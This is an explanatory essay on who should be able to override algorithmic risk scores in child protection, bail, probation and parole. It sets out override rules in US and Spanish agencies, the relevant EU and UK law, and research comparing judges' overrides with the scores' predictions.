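# Who should be able to override an algorithmic risk score in child protection and criminal justice

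## What is an override, and what does a rule about overrides decide?

A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely a stated harm is within a stated time. Child protection agencies use risk scores when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Courts, probation services and prisons use them when deciding whom to detain or release and how closely to supervise someone. An override is a decision by an authorised person or group to depart from the score's risk level or from the action attached to it. Nearly all agencies that use scores allow overrides, but there is no agreement on who should be able to make them. The decision could belong to one professional, a professional with a supervisor's approval, a team, a court, or a wider group that includes the person scored.

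Scores of this kind are older than computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess built one with the Illinois Parole Board, as Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). Burgess marked each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 facts, including age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the marks. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable marks committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Modern scores use more data and better statistics, but the principle is the same. A person's estimated risk is the rate at which the harm occurred among people with similar records.

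### From a phone call to an override

The following report to a child protection hotline is invented, but the procedure is the one the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes in *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024). Hotline staff in this Pennsylvania county have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since 2016.

A teacher calls to report that a nine-year-old boy has come to school hungry and unwashed. The county can choose whether to investigate this allegation of neglect or close it. It had that choice in 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The call screener takes the details, adds the boy's mother and her partner to the household, and checks the names against the county's data warehouse. The software then computes a score from 1 to 20.

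The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the statisticians trained the model to predict a narrower event, a judge ordering the child's removal from home within two years of the report. Removal stands in for harm because the county has a record of removals.

If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software has already set the decision to "screen in", which means to send the report for investigation. That setting is the default, the action that follows unless someone overrides it. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen out, which means to close the report without an investigation. Other reports have no default, and staff decide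 with the score as one piece of information.

Now the teacher mentions that the mother's partner died in the spring and that the boy's grandmother has since moved in to help. The data warehouse still lists the partner, who had a long record of violence. The screener tells the intake supervisor, who has authority to change the default, and the supervisor closes the report. This is a downward override, because it treats the case as less risky than its score indicates. If the score had been 5 and the supervisor had sent an investigator anyway, the override would have been upward.

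### The broken leg and the reply to it

The best-known argument for letting someone do this comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In Meehl's example, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero. The table can't account for it because whoever compiled the table had no set of Fridays with broken legs to count. A formula can only weigh facts that someone recorded for many people. Some decisive facts, such as the partner's death in the hotline case, are too rare for that, so a person who learns of one must be able to set the formula aside.

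The psychologist Gordon Allport argued against formulas in 1942. He held that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because the causes at work in his life are his own. Meehl agreed that every case is unique but thought that class rates could still guide prediction, and the evidence has supported Meehl. Recht cites a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two were about equally accurate in 48 percent, and the clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6 percent.

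Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice something the table misses, such as a broken leg, but added that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially" by counting how often such guesses come true. Recht calls this a rigged game. If both sides agree to judge by averages, and the future resembles the past, the best prediction for everyone with the same recorded facts is whatever happened most often to such people before, which is what a good formula computes. But this holds only if the clinician and the formula have the same data, and a broken leg is data the formula lacks. We can therefore only find out whether professionals' exceptions are sound by counting how often they turn out to be right.

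In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'" and make more wrong corrections than right ones. An Ulster University article, *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"* (2020), quotes the passage. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction reverses it, which repairs an error if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right. If the formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who picked exceptions at random would create four errors for each one repaired. Overrides raise accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that people choose to override.

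The Ulster article gives a courtroom version. Ten babies each face an 80 percent probability of significant harm if they go home. The judge reasons that two of the ten would be safe, and returns the two whose mothers promise to enter treatment. If those promises don't help predict which babies would be safe, the chance that the judge has picked the two safe ones is 1 in 45. The chance that both choices are wrong is about 60 percent. In that case two children are sent home to abuse and two are adopted needlessly, which makes four errors, compared with two if the judge had returned none. The example assumes that the algorithm already included everything anyone could know about the families. That assumption fails in a real broken-leg case, where the professional knows a new and decisive fact. The disagreement is therefore about how often a professional's reason is such a fact rather than a detail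 that merely feels like one.

Some early experiments support the pessimists. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe one in which people picked winners of a baseball award after learning of a rule that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who knew less about baseball did better than the experts, apparently because they used the rule more often, but neither group did as well as the rule alone. Dawes also tested colleagues who admitted graduate students at the University of Oregon. They believed they were seeing only applicants above a cut-off score, but Dawes included some from below it who had a particular strength that the score missed. His colleagues rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concede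 that researchers had tested the combination of formula and human correction in only a few settings.

### Counting the errors

Ten invented families show how the counting works. Three cases, with scores of 19, 16 and 9, end in harm. The other seven, with scores of 18, 14, 11, 8, 6, 4 and 2, do not. The agency investigates any family that scores 15 or above.

| | Ended in harm | Ended without harm |
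|---|---|---|
| Investigated (15 or above) | 19, 16 | 18 |
| Closed (below 15) | 9 | 14, 11, 8, 6, 4, 2 |

The family at 18 is a false positive because the agency treated the case as dangerous when it would have ended without harm. The family at 9 is a false negative because the agency treated the case as safe and it ended in harm. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a cut-off of 9, the agency would catch all three harmful cases but also investigate three families where no harm would have occurred.

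When researchers want a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, they usually use the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the three families with the bad outcome with each of the seven without it gives 21 pairs. The family with the bad outcome has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81.

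Overrides change these figures. If a worker learns of a broken leg and moves the family at 18 to the bottom of the list, the false positive disappears and the AUC rises to 0.90. If a worker is alarmed by the family at 6 and moves it to the top, there are two false positives and the AUC falls to 0.67.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied people on US federal probation and supervised release. Officers had changed the risk level of 27,480 of them. For this group, the original levels predicted rearrest within two years with an AUC of 0.67, and the changed levels with an AUC of 0.56. Officers had moved 17,001 of these people into the highest of four levels, and putting most of the group in one level does little to rank them by risk.

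All such figures depend on an observable outcome. When a court removes a child, nobody learns what would have happened at home, so any estimate of false positives among removals is partly guesswork.

### Correcting a prediction and departing from an action

The supervisor who closed the teacher's report was correcting a prediction, because the partner had died and the risk was lower than the score indicated. Suppose instead that the partner is alive and the score is sound, but a caseworker already visits the family every week. The supervisor might still close the report because a new investigation would add nothing. In that case, the supervisor accepts the prediction but rejects the action that would normally follow from it. The county's database could show the same entry for both decisions.

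Accuracy is a fair test of the correction but reveals little about whether the departure was justified. A judge might believe a prediction that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending and still pass a shorter sentence because the defendant is 18 and less to blame than an older person would be. If the defendant reoffends, the prediction was right and the judge never disputed it. Recording the sentence as a false negative would attribute to the judge a factual mistake that the judge did not make. The sentence may still have been wrong, but that depends on how much the defendant was to blame and how much risk the public should bear for the sake of fair punishment, which an AUC cannot determine.

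Agencies often mix reasons that bear on risk with reasons that don't. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for US detention centres, gives "parent refuses custody of the minor" as a common reason to override. Such a refusal may leave a child with nowhere to go, even if the risk of a new offence is low. The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services' *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI)* has a single list of mitigating factors that includes the youth's age, a parent's ability to supervise, and an offence less serious than the charge suggests. Supervision at home bears on risk. The other two may bear on risk, on what the youth deserves, or on both, and a researcher can't tell from a ticked box which the officer had in mind.

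The California manual for Structured Decision Making, SDM (2023), separates the acts more clearly. A worker who thinks the scored risk level is too low can raise it. A worker can also decline to open a case on a high-risk family that already receives suitable community services, in which case the risk level stays high in the record, with an explanation. But the manual also lists cases that are automatically rated "very high" risk because the incident was serious or the child is vulnerable, and these reasons concern how bad the harm would be at least as much as how likely it is. If a study finds that the raised levels predict poorly, it shows that the label misleads anyone who reads it as a probability, but not that the agency was wrong to take extra care.

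### The choices in an override rule

Agency rules prescribe a policy override for certain listed types of case, whatever the score. A professional makes a discretionary override using their own judgment of the case. Federal probation has both, and its listed types include sex offences and severe mental illness. Whoever writes the list controls policy overrides, while the officer mainly identifies the cases that fit it.

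A rule about discretionary overrides has to settle who proposes an override and who approves it. The proposer is usually the person who took the call or met the family, because they are the most likely to learn an important fact that the score leaves out. Under an approval rule, the override takes effect only when a second person, usually a supervisor, agrees.

The direction of an override also matters. SDM's discretionary override can only raise the risk level, while in Orange County, California, a downward change normally needs the unit supervisor's approval, according to OC Probation's *Juvenile Risk/Needs Assessment and Reassessment* (2025). A rule that permits only upward changes can prevent false negatives, but it cannot remove a false positive, however good the worker's information. For example, a worker who learned that a violent partner had died could not lower the level.

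A rule may also limit how far an override can move the risk level. SDM caps a discretionary override at one level, whereas in the federal data, 47 percent of the low-risk people whose levels officers overrode moved up three levels, to the highest. A cap limits the harm from a bad override, but it also keeps a good one from moving the level as far as it should, because a decisive fact seldom changes the risk by exactly one level.

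Written reasons make Meehl's check possible. NCJFCJ's *Juvenile Detention Checklist* (2021), from a US council of juvenile and family court judges, recommends that decision-makers document each reason and track how often overrides occur. Cohen and colleagues found that substance abuse was officers' most common reason for a discretionary override, at 25 percent. The federal score already includes substance abuse, so an officer who raises the risk level because of it counts the same fact twice. To allow only broken-leg overrides, an agency would have to require a fact that the score leaves out, and its staff would have to know what is in the score. In Allegheny County, screeners told researchers that they did not know which data the AFST used or how it weighted them.

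A rule about overrides also decides who sees the score. Allegheny's investigators never see it, so they can't rely on it or dispute it. By contrast, the Ulster article proposes that parents and their advisers should see the score and share in decisions to override it.

Finally, someone has to review the result. The approver judges the reason for an override when it is made. A reviewer of the teacher's report would check two years later whether a judge had ordered the boy's removal, and would do the same for every other child whose report a supervisor had closed against the default.

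## Who may override a score today, and what does the law require?

The supervisor who closed the teacher's report did not change the boy's score. Call screeners in Allegheny County cannot alter an AFST score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), so an override there changes only what the county does about the report. In California, however, a social worker who overrides a risk assessment raises the family's recorded risk level.

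### Child protection

The AFST's defaults have changed since 2016. Version 1, which the county used until November 2018, labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-ins", although supervisors could override the label at their discretion. Low scores had no default. Version 2 replaced the label with the high-risk protocol and added a low-risk protocol, which at first covered only reports with a score of 10 or less and no child under 12. The present, wider low-risk default dates from 26 October 2019 (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*).

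The official descriptions of the high-risk default differ on whether it applies to a high-scoring household whose only child is 16. An April 2019 methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services applies the default if any child is 16 or younger, but the on-screen message in the same table reads "Children Under Age 16 on Referral". Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also give 16 or under, while the department wrote "younger than 16" in April 2024.

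Most referrals have no default recommendation. In April 2019, before the county widened the low-risk protocol, 24 percent of referrals fell under the high-risk default and 4 percent under the low-risk one. Staff had full discretion over the other 72 percent. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations whatever the score, so staff have no discretion over those.

County documents also differ on who can override a default. The 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions* describes supervisors as the only caseworkers who decide whether to screen a report in or out, after hearing the call screener's recommendation. But a table note in the same document states that the screener has discretion too, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote elsewhere in 2019 that the flag did not oblige "the call-screener and/or supervisor" to screen in. The 2023 and 2024 accounts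 both name intake supervisors as the people who can override a default. Most likely, the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor decides, for every report. If so, needing the supervisor's agreement does not make overriding a default harder than following it, because both require that agreement.

A supervisor who closes a high-risk report has to justify the decision in writing. The 2019 table of rules lists no such requirement for a supervisor who investigates a low-risk report, so a downward override takes more effort than an upward one. The department was considering a "stronger approach" that year because the defaults had done little to bring decisions into line with the score. According to its 2024 account, supervisors can still override both defaults. Some Colorado counties give the hotline decision to a team instead.

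California's SDM risk assessment comes later, after an investigator has met the family. The social worker who responded to the report completes it within 30 days of the first face-to-face contact, then considers whether to override the result. A discretionary override can raise the risk level by only one step and cannot lower it, and it requires written reasons from the worker and a supervisor's approval. A policy override also needs a supervisor's approval, even though the agency itself set the four reasons that allow it.

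The one-step limit matters less than it seems to, because the four risk levels lead to only two recommendations. When there is no current safety threat, SDM recommends closing low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and offering services or opening a case at high or very high risk. When there is a threat, it recommends opening a case at every risk level. A discretionary override changes the recommendation only when it moves a family with no current safety threat from moderate to high risk. Other discretionary overrides affect how often a worker should visit once a case is open.

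Under SDM's instructions, a worker who declines to open a case on a high-risk family should explain why but doesn't need a supervisor's approval, although a county may have its own rule. So the formal limits are stricter for changing the risk label than for deciding whether to open a case, which is the decision that affects the family.

### Courts, probation and parole

At bail and sentencing, a judge sitting alone can depart from a score. Under New Jersey's bail statute, for example, pretrial services staff calculate a score and recommend release conditions, and a judge who orders something different must explain why in the release order. A defendant whom the judge detains can appeal. An appeal is a weaker check than requiring approval in advance, because the order takes effect first, somebody has to challenge it, and appeal judges usually ask whether the decision was a reasonable use of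 discretion rather than whether they would have made the same one.

Federal probation officers need a second signature to override a risk score. An officer scores each person on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and substance abuse. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a person with 13 points or more is classified as high risk. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes the judiciary's 2014 override policy. Under the policy, officers may raise or lower a person's risk level, but overrides should be relatively rare. The grounds for a policy override include sex offences, severe mental illness, persistent violence and, for young people, an extensive criminal history. An officer who overrides a score for any other reason must write a comprehensive justification.

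A supervising officer has to approve both kinds of override. Approving a policy override requires judgment, since someone must decide whether a person's violence is "persistent" or an illness "severe". For sex offenders, the policy recommends the highest level at the start of supervision, as a precaution while the officer looks into the case. The value of that override depends on whether anyone lowers the level afterwards.

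Parole boards decide as panels. In New York, at least two board members conduct the interview, under the state's *Parole release interview* rule. *Parole release decision-making*, another state rule, directs the board to be guided by the prisoner's risk and needs scores. If the board denies release in a way that departs from those scores, it must name the scale and give an individualised reason for the departure. Under the state's section 8002.3, the prisoner must receive detailed written reasons within two weeks. The board must also set a date for reconsidering the case, no more than 24 months after the interview.

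New York's rule requires a parole board to explain a departure from the score only when it denies release, which protects prisoners from unexplained detention. The rule does not require the board to explain releasing a high-scoring prisoner. Allegheny County, by contrast, requires written justification when an official is more lenient than the score, to protect children from unexplained decisions to do nothing.

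Prisoners have used the rule in litigation. In one New York case, the petitioner argued that the board had denied release without explaining, as required, why it was departing from the score. A 2025 bill in New York State would go further by letting courts review the board's reasons for an override. It would also bar the board from basing an override solely on information about the offence that led to the sentence. A board can accept the prediction and still refuse release because the crime was grave, so the bill would limit the board's moral judgment as well as its predictions.

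### Two Spanish systems

Spain's VioGén, which the Interior Ministry has run since 2007, deals with violence against women by partners and former partners. A police officer answers a questionnaire about the case, and software assigns a level of risk for another assault. Each level comes with a set of protective measures. Under the ministry's 2019 protocol, an officer who thinks the computed level is too low can raise it, but no officer can lower it. As with SDM, this restriction guards against leaving someone unprotected, but police may spend time on women who are in less danger.

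Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate several risks, including violence in custody, failure to return from leave and violent reoffending. The prison professionals who assess a prisoner can change the computed risk level. Under Spanish prison law, a supervising judge decides on conditional release and, except for prisoners already in the open regime, on leave of more than two days. The RisCanvi level does not bind the judge, who may refuse leave to a prisoner rated low risk or grant it to one rated high risk.

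### The American rules compared

The table covers departures from the score or from the action attached to it.

| Rule | Who proposes | Who approves or decides | Direction allowed | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST, high-risk default | Call screener | Intake supervisor | Downward | Written justification |
| AFST, low-risk default | Call screener | Intake supervisor | Upward | None listed in 2019 |
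| SDM, discretionary override | Social worker | Supervisor | Upward, one level | Written description |
| SDM, policy override | Social worker | Supervisor | Upward, to "very high" | One of four listed reasons |
| Bail, New Jersey | Prosecution or defence may argue for it | Judge | Both | Explanation in the release order |
| Sentencing, Wisconsin | Prosecution or defence may argue for it | Judge | Both | Grounds for the sentence apart from the score |
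| Federal probation, policy override | Officer | Supervising officer | Both | One of four listed criteria |
| Federal probation, discretionary override | Officer | Supervising officer | Both | Comprehensive justification |
| Parole, New York | Board panel | Board panel | Both | Individualised reason if a denial departs from the scores |

### State v. Loomis

The sentencing rule in the table comes from *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police connected the car with a shooting. A corrections officer's report to the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, that rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using them denied him due process because the company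 kept its formula secret and the scores described a group rather than him.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. A judge may use one when considering whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for probation. Any report containing the score must carry warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders disproportionately high. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it.

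A judge would probably struggle to keep these uses apart, because if a low score is a good reason to keep one offender out of prison, the lack of a low score helps explain why another goes in. *Loomis* therefore mainly requires that the judge be able to defend the sentence without the score, which implies that the judge must be free to disagree with it. The decision binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Loomis* also leaves agencies to decide whether the officer who prepares the report may change the risk level before the judge sees it.

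### When the score is itself the decision

European data protection law is concerned instead with decisions made without any human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

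Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee confirm each result. Human involvement must be meaningful, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it gave only general information and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, because the person deciding at the bank would not know the formula and SCHUFA would say it had only supplied a score.

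Suppose a child protection agency in an EU country bought its scores from an outside company and its supervisors followed them in almost every case. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the company's calculation could count as the decision, even though the agency's rules let supervisors override it. If the agency computed the scores itself, the simpler question would be whether the supervisors' involvement was meaningful. Either way, a court would look at both how staff use the score and what the rules permit. The court in *SCHUFA* did not say how often a person must disagree with a score before it stops being the decision. A low override rate is poor evidence by itself that the score is the decision, since staff may examine every case and find that the score is usually right.

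When the GDPR permits a fully automated decision based on a contract or consent, Article 22 lets the person scored demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Oddly, these Article 22 rights no longer apply if a supervisor has already exercised real judgment. The law requires human involvement, but it does not require a second person to check the first, and it does not specify whether the person involved should be a caseworker, a manager or a panel.

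A 2016 directive, rather than the GDPR, mostly covers police, prisons and probation services when they deal with crime. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. VioGén and RisCanvi fall under this directive. It is unsettled whether the test in *SCHUFA* also applies under the directive, because the court was interpreting the GDPR.

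### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes scoring. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

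The old article prohibited significant automated decisions, with some exceptions. The new ones generally allow them, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are still prohibited unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrower legal basis applies. Child protection files usually contain such data, so councils have gained less freedom than most organisations. Similar rules in the Data Protection Act 2018 apply to police, prisons and probation.

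UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but need not follow it, because the judgment came after Brexit. A British council could meet the new test with one properly informed social worker who is free to disagree with the score, or with a manager or a conference of professionals whose involvement is real.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general right to override, although it gives the right to staff at the organisation using the system, not to the person scored. Article 14 requires whoever develops a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, such as a prison service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

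Neither article specifies how many people should carry out the oversight or how senior they should be. Article 26 expressly leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources and activities for it, so a service could give the power to each officer, require a supervisor's signature, or set up a panel. Rules like VioGén's, which stop officers from lowering a level they believe is too high, may conflict with the words "override or reverse". The ministry could reply that Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that a limit which errs towards protecting victims meets that standard.

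The Act requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital allows one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

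An approval rule for overrides lets one person follow the score but requires a colleague's agreement to depart from it. The biometric rule does nearly the opposite, since one person can reject a match but needs a colleague's agreement to act on it. A hotline that copied the biometric rule would require two people to confirm a high-risk default before sending an investigator, and either of them could block the investigation. That would protect families from false positives but expose more children to false negatives. Whether acting on a score should take one person or two therefore depends on which error is worse, and lawmakers thought the danger with a face match was acting on a wrong one.

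### Does the AI Act cover these scores, and from when?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. As adopted in 2024, the annex includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending (such as RisCanvi) or of becoming a victim of crime (such as VioGén). The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement, so it covers prisons and probation services. It prohibits systems that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality.

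Annex III does not mention child protection. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A score that helps decide which families receive support at home would probably qualify. The text alone does not clearly establish whether a hotline score like the AFST does. The AFST selects families for investigation, which is not a benefit that anyone applies for, though a lawyer could argue that the investigation is how families in the system reach services. Another entry covers AI that helps a court apply the law to the facts, which might include a score used in a hearing about removing a child.

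The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so an agency could not exempt a listed score by calling it preparation for a human decision. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A checklist that adds up points using weights chosen by a committee may therefore fall entirely outside the Act, even if staff follow it more closely than they would a statistical model.

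The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

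The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone waiting for the right of oversight to take effect could also object to the delay, but because it postpones the Act's demands.

Public authorities may have even longer to bring older systems into compliance, because the Act as adopted gave them until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use. In the meantime, data protection law and national rules determine whether EU prisons and child protection agencies must ensure that someone can overrule the score.

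## When one professional overrides a score, who is right more often?

Agencies and lawmakers let people overrule a score because they assume those people will sometimes know better. Researchers have tested that assumption for bail judges, sentencing judges, probation and prison staff, and child protection workers. Most of the professionals they studied predicted less accurately than the score when they departed from it. The main exceptions are a minority of bail judges and the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who kept making sensible decisions when a software fault showed them wrong scores.

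### How good a reason has to be

The judge in the ten-babies example returned two babies because their mothers promised to enter treatment. Of the 45 possible pairs, one contains both of the babies who would be safe at home, 16 contain one of them, and 28 contain neither. If a mother's promise is unrelated to whether her baby would be safe, the judge makes 3.2 errors on average, compared with two for a judge who returns no babies.

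Sending more babies home does not help. As the Ulster article points out, the judge would have to return eight of the ten to have a better than even chance that no child is adopted needlessly. At least six of those eight would then suffer abuse.

Each baby has a one in five chance of being safe at home, so the odds are 1 to 4. A reason for returning a baby makes the return more likely right than wrong only if it is more than four times as common among families whose babies would be safe as among the others. The promise can't meet that standard if a quarter of the mothers in the other group would make it in court, even if every mother in the safe group would too. The death of a violent partner might meet it easily, because few families still at risk from that partner could report the death.

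This arithmetic treats a needless adoption and a return to abuse as equally bad. A judge who thought a needless adoption was four times as bad as a return to abuse would have no reason to prefer adoption for any of the ten, with or without a promise. But the judge would reach that view by weighing the harms differently rather than by predicting more accurately.

People find it hard to accept errors that they know are coming. The Ulster article describes experiments in which a light flashes red 80 percent of the time and green 20 percent, in random order. Someone who always guesses red is right 80 percent of the time. Most people instead guess green about a fifth of the time, which lowers their accuracy to 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Some report seeing patterns in the sequence.

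### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Predictions are easier to check at bail than at most other stages, because the law often gives the judge only one thing to predict. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there may consider only the risk of "pretrial misconduct", which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends detention for those with the highest score for new crime, about 16 percent of the total. The judges released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining, and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

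Court records show what people did after a judge released them against the algorithm's recommendation, but nobody can observe what people detained against it would have done if released. Because of this gap, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

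To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues first compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with the result of releasing the 80 percent who had the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier will therefore have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, even if the judge prefers to release more or fewer people.

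Judges had detained some of those low-scoring people, so their outcomes if released were unknown. The researchers estimated these outcomes using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, and which judge a defendant sees is largely a matter of chance, so every judge faces a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and the outcomes of those defendants are a good guide to what would happen if everyone with a low score were released.

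Suppose, with invented numbers, that three judges see similar groups of low-scoring defendants. The first releases 80 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released commit misconduct. The second releases 90 percent, with a misconduct rate of 12 percent, and the third releases 95 percent, with a rate of 13 percent. The misconduct rate rises by one point for every five-point rise in the release rate. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 percent for the whole group, including the defendants the judges kept in jail.

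The researchers drew such a line through the results of all 62 judges. At full release, the line reached 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated this for a series of score cut-offs and joined the estimates into a curve, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate. A judge whose actual misconduct rate is above the curve did worse than the algorithm. Because a judge with few cases could fall on the wrong side of the curve by chance, they adjusted for this before estimating how many judges were truly above it.

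An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the remaining 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

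The 90 percent is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge above the curve may still make many good exceptions, but the bad ones outweigh them.

These judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have done so. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among those released, but raised the total from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 defendants. It would also have freed the 17 percent who stayed in jail.

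The extended line is the part of the study most open to challenge, because few judges release everyone and its last stretch is therefore an estimate. Angelova and colleagues also ran the comparison with the line ending at the most lenient judge, making the best and worst possible assumptions about the few defendants beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Because judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the share was 91 percent.

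How these judges worked matters more for applying the result elsewhere. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. They therefore had little chance of learning an unusual fact that the score didn't account for. The study is good evidence against overrides made from a file, but weaker evidence against overrides by a worker who has spent an hour with a family.

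### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The division is rough, because the stronger group includes every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Still, the stronger group's misconduct rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and the weaker group's averaged 3.5 points higher.

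The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as criminal record. Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that estimate is imprecise because there were so few judges.

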